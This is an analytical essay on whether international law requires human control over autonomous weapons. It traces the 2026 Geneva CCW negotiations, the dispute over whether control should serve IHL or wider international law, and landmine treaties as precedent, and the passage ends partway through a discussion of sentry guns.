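# Human control over AI weapons and international law beyond humanitarian law

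## Human control as a legal requirement, and the laws it touches

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, identifies, selects and attacks targets without a human operator stepping in. Since 2013, governments have discussed whether international law should require human control over such weapons. The talks take place mostly in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with protocols on particular arms such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its parties decide by consensus, so one state can block a text. In September 2026 the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) adopted a report with possible rules. In November the treaty's Review Conference gave the group two more years to develop an instrument and left open whether it would be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

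Most of the debate about human control over AI weapons has concerned international humanitarian law (IHL), the law on conduct in armed conflict. IHL requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions. But states have also made rules about which weapons they may own or sell, when they may use force, whom they may kill outside war, and who is responsible when something goes wrong. A human-control requirement is any rule, binding or not, that people must judge, limit or direct what an autonomous weapon does. Such a requirement would bear on all these areas of law.

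### Which weapons count

In paragraph 25 of its report the GGE characterised a lethal autonomous weapon system as one or more weapons and "technological components operating together" that are "capable" of identifying, selecting and engaging a target so that someone dies, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The GGE's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, gave his understanding of this on the evening of the adoption, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. He said the characterisation depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers built it for. A weapon is still autonomous if people chose only the class of targets, for example if a crew tells it to attack tanks and it finds the tanks by itself. An attack apparently falls outside the characterisation if the personnel have themselves determined a specific group of targets, such as one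 particular formation.

Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that a remotely flown drone need not be an autonomous weapon, since its pilot may make every decision about targets and force. Software that only recommends targets isn't an autonomous weapon either. *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a page by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), gives the example of a vision system that draws an operator's attention to objects but cannot act on them. An officer who approves a machine's suggestions without time to examine them may contribute very little, but that is a problem with the quality of control, and it can also arise with weapons that are not autonomous.

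Autonomous weapons don't have to use artificial intelligence, and many are old. The United States defines them much as the GGE does and explicitly includes systems that an operator supervises and can override. Under the US definition, Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, count missile interceptors, anti-radiation missiles and even landmines as autonomous weapons. They think the GGE's wording is too broad because even a system that attacks only equipment is "capable of" killing people if debris lands on a town. The lawyer Aurel Sari raises a related problem in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). In a network of sensors, software and launchers, the parts that together find and hit a target may change from one attack to the next, so it may not be possible to say in advance what "the system" is, which a state would need to know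 to review a new weapon for legality.

### What people would have to control

The British organisation Article 36 popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. Campaigners and many states use it to mean control that goes beyond nominal approval. Almost everyone accepts some version of the idea. By 2018 all five permanent members of the UN Security Council had agreed that people must stay involved to some extent, according to Amoroso and Tamburrini's *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*. The five had not agreed on what that involvement should be or when it was needed.

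Amoroso and Tamburrini adapt a five-level scale from the roboticist Noel Sharkey that sorts human control by how much the person does. At the first level, a person selects the target and starts the attack. At the second, a program suggests targets and a person chooses among them. At the third, a program selects a target but must wait for approval. At the fourth, a program selects and attacks while a person watches and can abort. At the fifth, the program does everything after activation, guided by the mission goals. Paragraph 25 covers roughly the last two levels.

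The scale measures control over the machine. People can also control a weapon's effects by deciding beforehand what kinds of target it may attack, in what area, for how long and how many times, so that whatever it does stays within limits someone has judged acceptable. Drafters in Geneva combined both under the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The measures in the December draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) include limits on targets, time and area, a means of deactivating the weapon, a responsible chain of command and a bar on the weapon significantly changing its own mission parameters without a human. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argues in an advocacy paper that operators keep control and judgement over force when states ban unpredictable systems and those that target people, and limit the targets, area, duration and scale of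 the rest.

Control over effects is indirect, and people exercise most of it before activation, when they do not yet know which object the weapon will pick. Whether such control is enough is disputed. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by AWS*, argues that the duty to verify a target attaches to the actual person or object selected, so nobody can fully discharge it when activating the weapon. Amoroso and Tamburrini similarly criticize what they call the Dutch approach, which locates control in commanders' planning. Planning does little to control attacks on targets of opportunity, which appear after the plan is made. By contrast, Türkiye told the GGE that references to control should not be read as requiring constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use.

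An air-defence battery shows why neither camp can have a single formula. When a missile approaches a base, the crew have only seconds, too few to study the track and approve a shot, so they set the battery to automatic and it fires at whatever fits its target profile. They can still stop it, but a veto that must be used within seconds, from a radar plot, gives them little control. The more important decisions come earlier: when to switch to automatic, which part of the sky to cover and what the profile includes. According to *Increasing Complexity* (2023), a report by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, such systems have caused less alarm than newer ones because the user is on the spot and understands the surroundings, and the profile, munitions in the sky, is simple. Amoroso and Tamburrini would normally insist that a person choose the target, but they accept supervision with a veto for weapons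 that defend occupied sites or vehicles, and they name the American Phalanx, the Israeli Iron Dome and the German MANTIS. If the same launcher loitered over a town and used learned target recognition, the crew's earlier decisions would give them far less idea of what it would hit.

How much human control is enough also depends on its purpose. Amoroso and Tamburrini identify three: preventing unlawful attacks, ensuring that someone can be held responsible for an attack, and keeping decisions about people's lives with moral agents. A good off-switch may be enough for the first. The second requires a person who knew enough to be responsible. The third is the most demanding, and it is hard to see how limits on where and for how long a weapon operates could satisfy it, since the machine would still choose who dies. I think much of the disagreement between the two camps over "enough" control is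 about these purposes.

### How a requirement could become law

States could write human control into a treaty as a new duty. Austria wants a CCW protocol. ICRC (2026) urged states to obtain a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument in 2027 that includes a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly. The UN Secretary-General and the Stop Killer Robots coalition also want a binding treaty. By September 2026, 76 states supported moving to negotiations, including 70 full parties to the CCW, a majority of its members, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). But the CCW works by consensus, so a majority is not enough to start negotiations. The United States and Russia opposed a binding agreement in November, and the conference settled on the word "develop" after some delegations objected to "negotiate", according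 to the Swiss broadcaster RTS, as relayed in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

A second possibility is that existing law already requires human control, without a new treaty. This follows if a commander cannot distinguish civilians from combatants, or judge proportionality, without some control over the weapon. Russia's position is close to this. In the transcript of preparations for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, its delegate called human control an important element in ensuring compliance with international law, but saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted each state to choose the forms of control. Türkiye accepted the GGE report on the understanding that its references to control and judgement set no standard beyond existing IHL. The report treats control as a means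 of complying with the law, though delegations disagreed to the end about which law paragraphs 35 to 38 should refer to.

On that reading, states must keep human control only because compliance requires it, so a state that could show its weapon complied just as well unsupervised would have no such duty. Those who think machines should not decide to kill, even when they do so accurately, therefore need a new treaty or another existing rule as the basis for the duty.

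Finally, a government can bind its own forces through policy, or make a political promise to other states. The United States has long favoured this approach. Since 2012 a Pentagon directive has required designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The 2023 version, which CNAS (2023) published with commentary, applies throughout the Department of Defense, from design to use. In the same year the United States launched a political declaration on responsible military use of AI, which dozens of governments endorsed. Governments can adopt policies quickly and make them quite detailed, but they can also drop them quickly, and other states then have no legal claim. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* cites a January 2026 Pentagon memo on accelerating military AI as a sign of where American policy is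 heading.

### One strike under six bodies of law

Suppose the battery stands near a border and its owner bought it abroad. One night, in automatic mode, it shoots down a light aircraft that has strayed over from the neighbouring country, killing the two civilians aboard.

If there is an armed conflict, IHL lawyers will ask whether the crew took feasible precautions to check what they were firing at, while lawyers in other fields would first ask different questions.

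Arms control law governs which weapons states may develop, hold, deploy or transfer, and in what numbers. Its rules mostly apply before anyone fires. An arms-control lawyer would ask whether the state was allowed to have this battery with this automatic mode, and the answer would be the same even if the aircraft had never come near it.

Human rights law protects individuals against states, in peace as well as in war. Under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966), no one may be arbitrarily deprived of life, and states must investigate killings by their own forces. A human rights court would ask whether it was necessary to kill these two people and whether the authorities had planned the battery's use to limit the risk of such deaths.

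The neighbouring state may see the shot as an attack on itself. The law on the use of force, which rests on the UN Charter of 1945, forbids states to use force against each other except in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's authorisation. The question is whether a shot that no person decided on counts as force against the neighbouring state and, if so, whether anything justified it. The preamble to the UN General Assembly's *A/RES/80/57* lists escalation and a lower threshold for conflict among the risks of autonomous weapons.

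State responsibility differs from the three bodies of law just described. Those contain what lawyers call primary rules, which tell a state what to do or not to do, such as not to kill arbitrarily or attack its neighbour. State responsibility supplies secondary rules, which settle what follows when a state breaks a primary rule. The UN's International Law Commission set out the main ones in its 2001 Articles on State Responsibility. A state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its obligations, and it must then stop and make full reparation. Attribution means treating the conduct of a person or group as the conduct of the state. The neighbour's lawyers would ask whether the battery's shot was an act of the state that owned it, and which obligation it broke. The first question is easy to answer if the state's own soldiers ran the battery.

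The legal effect of lacking human control depends on the source of the requirement. A treaty duty of human control would be a primary rule of its own. The state would breach it by running the battery without the required control, even if the shot was otherwise lawful and perhaps even if the battery never fired. If the requirement is only an interpretation of existing duties, the absence of control helps to prove that the state broke some other rule. A breach of national policy alone gives the neighbour no legal claim.

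The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 bars a selling state from authorising an export if it knows that the buyer would use the weapons for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes. In other cases, the state must weigh the risk of serious violations before it approves the sale. The question about the downed aircraft therefore shifts back to what the seller knew, or should have found out, about how the buyer would run the battery when it licensed the export. The transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) shows that Armenia told the GGE in its last week that it would have liked the text to address transfers and the diversion of such weapons to others.

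The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court, holds individuals responsible for war crimes, crimes against humanity, genocide and aggression, and it normally requires intent and knowledge. It also makes commanders liable in some circumstances for crimes by forces under their control, but "control" there has its own legal test and refers to control over people, not machines. A prosecutor would ask who, if anyone, had a guilty mind when the battery fired. Amoroso and Tamburrini foresee that there may be no such person. The commander, the programmers, the manufacturer and the officials who reviewed the weapon could each argue that they played a limited part in the decision and could not predict the machine's behaviour, and the court might be unable to establish intent, knowledge or recklessness in any of them.

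## The dispute in Geneva over which law a human-control rule should serve

Delegates to the GGE named nearly all of these bodies of law in the first days of September 2026, while arguing over a few words in their draft. They disagreed about whether human control should serve IHL alone or international law more widely.

The choice affects how much control is enough. A crew could have enough control to satisfy IHL and still be unable to judge whether killing a particular person is necessary, or to recognise that an aircraft on the radar belongs to a neighbour with whom their country is at peace.

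### How the wording changed

Under the GGE on LAWS draft of 18 December 2025, states could use autonomous weapons only "in accordance with IHL", but they needed human judgement and control to ensure compliance with "international law, in particular IHL". In August 2026 the chair, In den Bosch, suggested adding "international law, in particular" to the rule on use, then paragraph 35, to match the control rule in paragraph 36. According to the United Nations transcript of 1 September (which, like the other transcripts, has no official status), he presented this as a matter of alignment. Türkiye, the first delegation to respond, asked him to remove the words.

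Two days later, in his revised draft of 3 September, he aligned the paragraphs differently. The rule on use now followed the preamble of the CCW, which refers to "the rules of international law applicable in armed conflict", and he changed the control rule to match, according to the United Nations transcript for that day. He had also deleted an earlier paragraph, so the paragraphs delegates had been calling 35 to 38 became 34 to 37.

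The GGE adopted its report the following night, officially on 4 September because the chair had the clock stopped, though it was already the 5th in Geneva. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the text was not yet public that weekend, and accounts of it differ. Human Rights Watch reported that states had narrowed its scope from all international law to IHL only. A week later, In den Bosch told the committee preparing the Review Conference that the report requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict", according to the United Nations transcript. His description matches the draft of 3 September, so it is probably closer to the actual wording, and Human Rights Watch was probably describing the effect of that wording. If he is right, the control rule ended up narrower than in December and the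 rule on use slightly wider.

The chair changed other paragraphs on 3 September too. The right-hand column below gives what he announced that day.

| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | Chair's revision of 3 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Using the weapons | Only in accordance with IHL | Wording of the CCW preamble |
| Human judgement and control | To ensure compliance with international law, in particular IHL | Matches the rule on use |
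| Making, acquiring or transferring weapons that cannot comply with IHL | States refrain, except for training and countermeasures | Deleted |
| Legal review of new weapons | Whether international law would prohibit their use | Adjusted to states' differing obligations |
| Responsibility of states and individuals | Under applicable international law | No change announced |
| Preventing and suppressing violations | Violations of international law, including IHL | Adjusted to states' differing obligations under IHL |
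| Investigating incidents | Possible violations of IHL | Reduced to the essentials |

The reference to wider international law therefore seems to have lasted best in the paragraph on responsibility. It matters least there, because general international law holds states responsible for their wrongful acts regardless of what the GGE writes.

The final text also omits several of the concrete measures that the December draft listed under human control. The draft would have confined the weapons to a defined perimeter and to military objects, and United Nations records show that the Stop Killer Robots coalition expressed regret on 1 September that this had been removed. The chair dropped the limit on the number of engagements for lack of consensus. Human Rights Watch adds that the final version no longer mentions ethical considerations or the design and development of the weapons, and it blames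 Russia, the United States and others for weakening the text. A rule against a weapon changing its own mission parameters was apparently removed at the very end, since Türkiye was still commenting on it a few hours before the adoption and France listed it a week later among the elements missing from the report. At the same meeting as France, Austria complained that a few delegations had brought "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute.

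### The case for wider international law

Bangladesh made the fullest argument for the broad formula on 1 September. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate said that the legality of using these weapons does not arise from IHL alone, and mentioned the law on the use of force, state responsibility, human rights and international criminal law. Bangladesh wanted to avoid narrowing the legal framework by accident, and was not asking states to accept new obligations.

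Other delegations responded to the worry that a broad formula would bring in too much law. Portugal pointed out that the chair had written "applicable international law", which excludes rules that don't apply to the situation. Norway agreed. Ukraine cited a precedent in IHL, Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The article requires states to check new weapons against any rule of international law that applies to them, and Ukraine's delegate thought that maritime, air and space law could matter too. Pakistan argued that some obligations arise before anyone contemplates an attack, so a paragraph confined to armed conflict would be "only part of the story".

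These examples don't all support the broad wording equally. State responsibility consists of secondary rules, and nobody needs control over a weapon to comply with them. International criminal law is a more complicated case. Sri Lanka argued that if control becomes a purely technical exercise, courts will struggle to hold a commander responsible for a software failure. Panama likewise said that human control helps to establish who is responsible. That is a good reason to want human control, but it concerns accountability, which the drafts covered in separate paragraphs. The broad wording makes the most difference for human rights law and the law on the use of force, because a state can violate these through a weapon that nobody adequately controls.

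### The case for IHL alone

Türkiye said that the broad wording could bring in bodies of law that were not designed to regulate hostilities and that the GGE had not studied. The group's mandate partly supports this, since the experts were to work "in the context of the objectives and purpose of the convention", as the chair recalled when opening the last session (United Nations transcript, 31 August). The CCW rests on the principles of IHL that prohibit indiscriminate weapons and weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, as the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* explains. The GGE had thirty days of formal meetings in three years and spent most of them on how to apply those principles to autonomous weapons.

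Israel's delegate objected that the paragraph was about armed conflict, so a reference to wider law risked importing obligations from other legal regimes. Israel also argued that judgement and control are "not themselves a standalone rule of IHL", only possible ways of supporting compliance with the rules. On this view, the law requires a result, such as sparing civilians to the extent required, and armed forces may choose how to achieve it through the system's design, limits on its operation, mission planning and the decision to activate it. If a text required a human decision at a particular point, an attack that harmed no civilian and broke no other rule could still violate it.

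Like Israel, Australia sees control as a means of complying with IHL and not a distinct obligation. The United States noted that weapons have had automated controls for decades, and that these controls have carried out human judgements about what the law requires. Türkiye added an argument from customary law, the unwritten law that binds states generally. A customary rule needs consistent practice by states and their belief that the law requires it. Türkiye thought there wasn't yet enough of either to establish a separate duty of human control, though it said it fully agreed with human control as a policy.

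Some states accept that human control is a means of complying with the law and still think it is obligatory. Denmark said that IHL contains no explicit rule on human judgement and control, but that complying with it when using an autonomous weapon always requires some human involvement. The ICRC told the meeting that IHL doesn't necessarily require direct control over the weapon, but does require people to control its effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. It derives this duty from existing rules, under which users must be able to anticipate, direct and limit what their weapons do.

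Israel's point about means and rules also doesn't show that control should serve IHL only, because if control is a way of obeying the law, it can be a way of obeying human rights law wherever that law applies. The objection about importing obligations is relevant to the wording of the rule, but using the word "applicable" addresses most of it.

The United States had a narrower objection that is harder to dismiss. Its delegate said the broad framing suggested that control and human judgement derive from other bodies of law and perhaps have some legal status there. Lawyers often cite texts that states adopt by consensus as evidence of what those states believe the law is. Someone suing a government over a drone strike could cite such a paragraph to argue that human rights law contains its own duty of human control, which no human rights treaty mentions. A government that rejects this duty has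 reason to object to wording that could help establish it, even if the wording itself creates no obligation.

### The American compromise

The United States proposed the phrase "the rules of international law applicable in armed conflict", which the chair later took up. It comes from the CCW preamble. Additional Protocol I defines it to cover the rules in agreements that bind the parties to the conflict and generally recognised principles and rules that apply to armed conflict. The definition does not limit these to IHL.

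Delegations then interpreted the phrase in several ways. Norway thought that it meant much the same as the chair's broad wording and would cover human rights law to the extent that that law applies in armed conflict. Australia thought that it included state responsibility. Utrecht University and the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security said in a joint statement that it would clearly cover arms control treaties and leave each state free to keep its own view about other areas of law. Their speaker also criticised the phrase "in particular IHL", saying that IHL either applies or does not. Israel said that it could consider the proposal positively. Canada endorsed it, although in the transcript its delegate seems to describe the result as compliance with IHL in armed conflicts. Colombia preferred the chair's version but was willing to accept the American one if necessary.

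The phrase won support because delegations could accept it without settling what it included. Norway's reading has good legal support, since the International Court of Justice has held that human rights law continues to apply in wartime. States that dispute how far it applies can read the same words more narrowly. On any reading, the phrase leaves out law that matters only outside armed conflict, so the compromise does not resolve Pakistan's objection. Peacetime law governs whether the battery near the border should be in automatic mode, at least until fighting starts. The CCW preamble recalls the UN Charter's prohibition of force in a separate passage from the rules applicable in armed conflict, which suggests that its drafters saw them as distinct.

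### Whose control, and when

Delegates also argued about what the rule required of people. The December draft used the phrase "human judgement and control", which the chair reversed to "control and human judgement". Israel had objected that the old order could suggest ongoing human control while the weapon operates. The United States said that the GGE had never agreed on the term "human control". Pakistan replied that people set the area, the duration and the target profile and keep the ability to switch the weapon off, and that "there is no other actor who would do these things". Attaching "human" only to judgement might suggest that a machine could control itself. Sweden and Belgium reminded the meeting that "judgement and control" was already a compromise for states that had wanted "meaningful human control". The new order stayed in the text. Türkiye used it in its closing statement, and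 the United States used it a week later.

To balance the change, the chair had proposed a second sentence for the control paragraph. Human beings would exercise control "directly or indirectly", provided they determined from the anticipated effects of an attack that it would comply with IHL. Delegations on both sides disliked this condition. Israel and the United States said that existing law does not require a specific determination of legality for each use. Norway and Pakistan thought the condition required too little, because a single determination before activation might satisfy it. Norway cited Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, under which armed forces must take constant care to spare civilians and so must reassess when circumstances change. Pakistan's delegate gave the example of a state that forecasts in good faith that its weapon will behave lawfully. That state would meet its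 duty even if it could not restrain the weapon afterwards.

Ireland proposed that people should instead keep the capacity "to give effect to that judgment throughout the operation of the system". Its delegate worried about weapons that operate for long periods, because a judgement made before activation becomes less meaningful as time passes. Singapore answered that nobody could do this in air defence. Finland said every weapon has a point of no return, after which no one can call off the attack. Norway didn't think Ireland's wording required constant supervision. In its view, if the law requires a judgement at some moment, a person must be able to apply that judgement to the weapon at that moment.

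Norway's version gives a reasonable test. It also shows why the choice of law mattered, because the moments that call for judgement depend on which rules people are trying to follow. Under IHL, the battery's crew would need to reassess if, for example, a civilian airliner entered the area. If control also had to serve the law on the use of force, they might also need to reassess when a ceasefire began or the threat crossed a border.

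The delegations were closer on the measures of control in paragraph 38 than their speeches suggested. Ireland, Egypt and the ICRC wanted the list to be mandatory, while South Korea, Canada, Australia and Israel saw it as a set of examples. The ICRC pointed out that some items require only that users be able to limit or deactivate a weapon, not that they do so every time. The United States preferred a longer, optional list, but it named three measures that IHL always requires in an attack: using the weapon within a responsible chain of command, assessing its anticipated effects and limiting the harm to civilians. How thorough an assessment must be would then depend on what is feasible, for example in the time available.

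### What the narrower wording would change

The narrower wording changes very little for now because the report is not binding, as France and Portugal reminded other delegations during the final days. The wording would matter if states copied it into a protocol to the CCW.

Article 1 of the CCW confines the treaty to armed conflict. It originally covered wars between states, occupation and certain wars of national liberation. In 2001 the parties extended it to civil wars, for states that accept the amendment, but expressly excluded riots and other internal disturbances. The December draft reflected this limit in a bracketed phrase at the start, "Within the scope of the application of the CCW". Even the broad formula would therefore not have regulated a police robot at a demonstration, or the border battery in peacetime. Human Rights Watch's complaint that states cut wider international law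 is fair, but the cut didn't remove a rule for policing, because a CCW protocol on the usual terms couldn't have supplied one. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the campaign group Mines Action Canada told the GGE in 2025 that the treaty's drafters had not envisaged such autonomous weapons on the battlefield or on borders.

The difference would show up within armed conflict, most clearly under occupation. Suppose an occupying army puts an autonomous gun at a checkpoint. The CCW applies, but much of the soldiers' work there is ordinary policing, which human rights law largely governs. If control has to serve only IHL, the army must take the required precautions and make sure the gun fires only at people the army may lawfully attack. If control also has to serve human rights law, someone may need to be able to judge whether an approaching person could be stopped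 without being killed. A court that followed Norway could still read this second requirement into the phrase "international law applicable in armed conflict", but could not easily read it into a text that mentioned IHL alone.

Deleting the paragraph on making and transferring weapons could have larger effects, because it leaves the text with much less to do with arms control. A CCW protocol can contain duties that apply in peacetime, as the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers does by banning their transfer. The chair explained on 3 September that some delegations could not accept "shall", because it implied treaty language, while "should" risked weakening obligations that states already have. He left the matter to possible future negotiations. Ukraine had also asked whether the paragraph was meant to work like the absolute bans in treaties on weapons of mass destruction, according to the United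 Nations transcript of 2 September, and Australia had wanted any future instrument to set out how the exception for countermeasures would operate. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion.

Article 2 of the CCW might seem to suggest that a protocol mentioning only IHL could displace the other bodies of law. It provides that nothing in the convention detracts from other obligations that states have under "international humanitarian law applicable in armed conflict". It does not mention human rights law or the UN Charter, so a government might argue that the treaty leaves obligations under them unprotected.

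The argument is weak. Article 2 prevents the misreading that the convention's specific rules replace the rest of IHL. It doesn't follow that the convention replaces everything it doesn't mention. A new treaty generally affects an older obligation only if the parties intend it to, or if a state cannot comply with both. A state can keep enough control to satisfy both IHL and human rights law, so there is no conflict. Article 103 of the UN Charter further protects the law on the use of force, because it gives Charter obligations priority over those in any other treaty.

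The text's silence on wider international law could still affect how it is interpreted. A government might argue that a protocol on autonomous weapons is lex specialis, the more specific rule, and so settles how much control a state needs in wartime, even when a human rights court is judging a death. It could add that states considered a reference to wider international law in 2026 and removed it. But there is only modest support for that argument in the record. The chair said he was adopting language all parties had already accepted, and Norway had explained in the open meeting that it understood the American phrase to include human rights law where it applies.

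The drafts also contained a version of the Martens clause, which the Russian diplomat Fyodor Martens introduced at the Hague Peace Conference of 1899 and which also appears in the CCW preamble. Under the clause, civilians and combatants in cases that no treaty covers remain protected by principles of international law derived from custom, "from the principles of humanity and from the dictates of public conscience". It was paragraph 30 of the September 2026 draft. The clause was particularly important to Armenia, and the chair did not list it among his changes on 3 September.

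Lawyers disagree about the legal effect of the Martens clause. At the least, it stops a government from arguing that whatever the treaties don't prohibit is allowed. Some campaigners go further and argue that letting a machine decide whom to kill directly violates the principles of humanity and the public conscience, which would make human control a duty even for a weapon that never hit the wrong target. Few governments have accepted that the clause can prohibit a weapon by itself, and votes at the UN are better evidence of what states want than of what they believe the law already requires. The clause protects "the civilian population and the combatants", which are terms from the law of war, so it does little for someone whom a machine kills in peacetime.

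### The Review Conference and the General Assembly

The GGE recommended that the Review Conference endorse its elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue. The group's 2023 mandate was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Austria, South Africa and Switzerland wanted the next mandate to authorise negotiations. Switzerland wanted a binding instrument but was open to combining binding and political commitments. India preferred continued deliberations in which states would also compare how they apply the agreed elements at home.

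Russia wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion and said that taking the subject elsewhere would be counterproductive. Reuters had reported in March that both Russia and the United States considered existing law sufficient. In September the United States nevertheless proposed expanding the talks, in ways that would not commit it to a treaty. It asked for a mandate of several years, more meetings each year, and subgroups on legal and technical questions. Its delegate wanted the group to work out in more detail how IHL rules apply to these weapons, and wanted states to exchange information about their practice.

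The conference met from 16 to 20 November and gave the experts a two-year mandate that these states could accept, to "develop" an instrument whose legal form is undecided. The American delegate had already spoken in September of what the group would need "to develop an instrument". The experts are to meet again in 2027. Their task is now to produce an instrument, whereas the 2023 mandate covered only elements of one, but any state can still prevent it from becoming binding.

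Panama had suggested looking at another route, Article 8 of the CCW. It allows a majority of the parties, if there are at least eighteen of them, to have a conference convened on a new protocol. The 70 parties that supported negotiations by September would be enough. But the conference would have to adopt the protocol by consensus, as states did with the convention itself, so the majority could not adopt one if another state objected.

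The UN General Assembly can adopt resolutions without consensus. In October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution on autonomous weapons in its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, compared with 156 a year earlier. The 2025 resolution called on the CCW's parties to finish the set of elements "with a view to future negotiation" (Stop Killer Robots, 2025). Such resolutions don't bind states, but the Assembly could address borders and policing as well as armed conflict. So far it has stayed close to Geneva's approach. In resolution 80/57, it reaffirmed that states must not use weapons that cannot comply with IHL and welcomed the GGE's work. India, South Korea and South Africa, like Russia, have warned against spreading the subject over several forums.

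The wording on international law may well come up again in 2027. Switzerland told the preparatory committee that important elements missing from the September report should still be considered. Human Rights Watch, which had wanted more references to human rights law and a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, said on 1 September that those changes could wait for negotiations.

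## The landmine ban and arms control over weapons set off by their victims

In September 2026 the GGE's chair cut the paragraph on making, acquiring and transferring weapons, which was the part of the Geneva text closest to arms control. States already have experience of this kind of rule from landmines. An anti-personnel mine goes off when somebody steps on it or catches a wire, perhaps years after a soldier laid it, so nobody decides when it fires or whom it hits. States have restricted mines since 1907, and most have now banned anti-personnel mines.

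### Limits on mines, 1907 to 1996

The earliest rules protected shipping from automatic contact mines, which explode when a hull touches them, whoever owns the ship. Delegates at The Hague in 1907 conceded in their preamble that they could not forbid these mines, so they limited them. In the text published by the US State Department, Article 1 forbids unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them "ceases to control them". Anchored mines must become harmless if they break loose. While they remain anchored, states must do their utmost to disarm them within a limited time. Once nobody is watching the mines, states must also warn shipowners of the danger zone as soon as military needs allow.

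The convention does not define control. Judging by these rules, control meant that someone stayed close enough to watch the mines and keep other ships away, but nobody had to choose which ship to sink.

The convention had little direct effect. It applies only if every state in the war is a party, and according to the article *1907 Hague Convention VIII* it has never strictly applied in any war since. It also covers only contact mines, not modern influence mines, which react to a ship's magnetic field or noise. The article still concludes that the convention influenced customary law on sea mines. A rule on autonomous weapons could become outdated just as quickly if its drafters tied it to one technology, such as machine learning.

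On land, the CCW's parties adopted a protocol on mines in 1980 and tightened it in 1996 as Amended Protocol II, the *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines* (1996). Anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter must destroy themselves, and no more than 10% may fail to do so within 30 days. Each mine also needs a back-up, such as a battery that runs down, so that at most one in a thousand still works after 120 days.

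Soldiers may lay longer-lived mines by hand, but only in an area that they mark, fence and monitor, and they must normally clear it before they leave. As an exception, a unit may use mines that throw fragments in an arc of less than 90 degrees without a fence for up to 72 hours, if it stays right beside them and watches the area to keep civilians out.

These limits on area, time and supervision resemble those the December 2025 draft listed for autonomous weapons. They control a mine's effects, but a working mine inside the fence still reacts to anyone who comes near it.

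### The 1997 ban and mines fired on command

The parties to the 1997 Mine Ban Convention, also called the Ottawa treaty, agreed to give up all anti-personnel mines, no matter how well the mines are fenced or how soon they expire. Article 2, as published by the UN's mine action service (UNMAS) in *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer*, defines an anti-personnel mine as one "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person" and able to disable, wound or kill. It defines a mine as a munition designed to be "placed under, on or near the ground" or another surface, and to go off because a person or vehicle is there, comes close or touches it.

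Amended Protocol II has nearly the same definition, but it covers only mines "primarily designed" to be exploded by a person. According to the Dutch treaty database Verdragenbank, Austria declared in 1998 that the word "primarily" was included to clarify the status of anti-vehicle mines with anti-handling devices, which go off when somebody tampers with the mine. The 1997 landmine ban leaves out "primarily" and provides in a separate sentence that an anti-vehicle mine does not become an anti-personnel mine merely because it has such a device.

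A mine that a soldier fires by remote control falls outside the definition because the soldier, rather than the victim, makes it explode. The best-known example is the Claymore, which throws fragments in one direction. It is lawful when a soldier fires it by cable but banned if fitted with a tripwire. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* quotes one party's explanation that the soldier "assesses the situation and makes a deliberate decision as to detonation". Amended Protocol II still forbids the indiscriminate use of command-fired charges, which it calls "other devices".

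Human Rights Watch infers from this distinction between tripwire and cable that human control was a key factor in deciding which weapons to ban. The preamble gives other reasons, including the people whom mines kill or maim every week, the obstacles to rebuilding and to refugees' return, and the harm mines do for years after armies lay them. But states also banned mines that destroy themselves within weeks, which they had regulated only a year earlier and could have exempted if lasting harm had been their only concern. This is good evidence for the Human Rights Watch reading, though not conclusive, since self-destruct mechanisms sometimes fail and an exemption would have made the ban harder to police.

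The Mine Ban Convention bans anti-personnel mines but not anti-vehicle mines, although nobody decides when either kind fires. The precedent therefore supports a rule against weapons that are meant to hurt people and are set off by their presence, not a general rule against weapons that fire by themselves. The ICRC's current proposal makes a similar distinction between autonomous weapons that target people and those that don't. *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard's human rights clinic, proposed banning weapons that select human targets from data "like weight, heat, or sound", and pressure mines already select their victims by weight.

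### Sentry guns and loitering munitions under the definition

The convention's definition of an anti-personnel mine could cover some autonomous weapons without any new treaty. Read literally, it covers a munition that is designed to be placed on or near the ground or another surface, explodes because of a person's presence, proximity or contact, and injures or kills. A government could contest several steps in the reading that follows.

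Suppose an army mounts a machine gun with a thermal camera on a tower, and the gun shoots anyone who enters a strip of land below. Like a landmine, the gun is set off by a person's presence and kills. But it is probably outside the convention because it is not a munition. Its munitions are bullets, which nobody places on the ground, and "exploded" poorly describes a gun firing.

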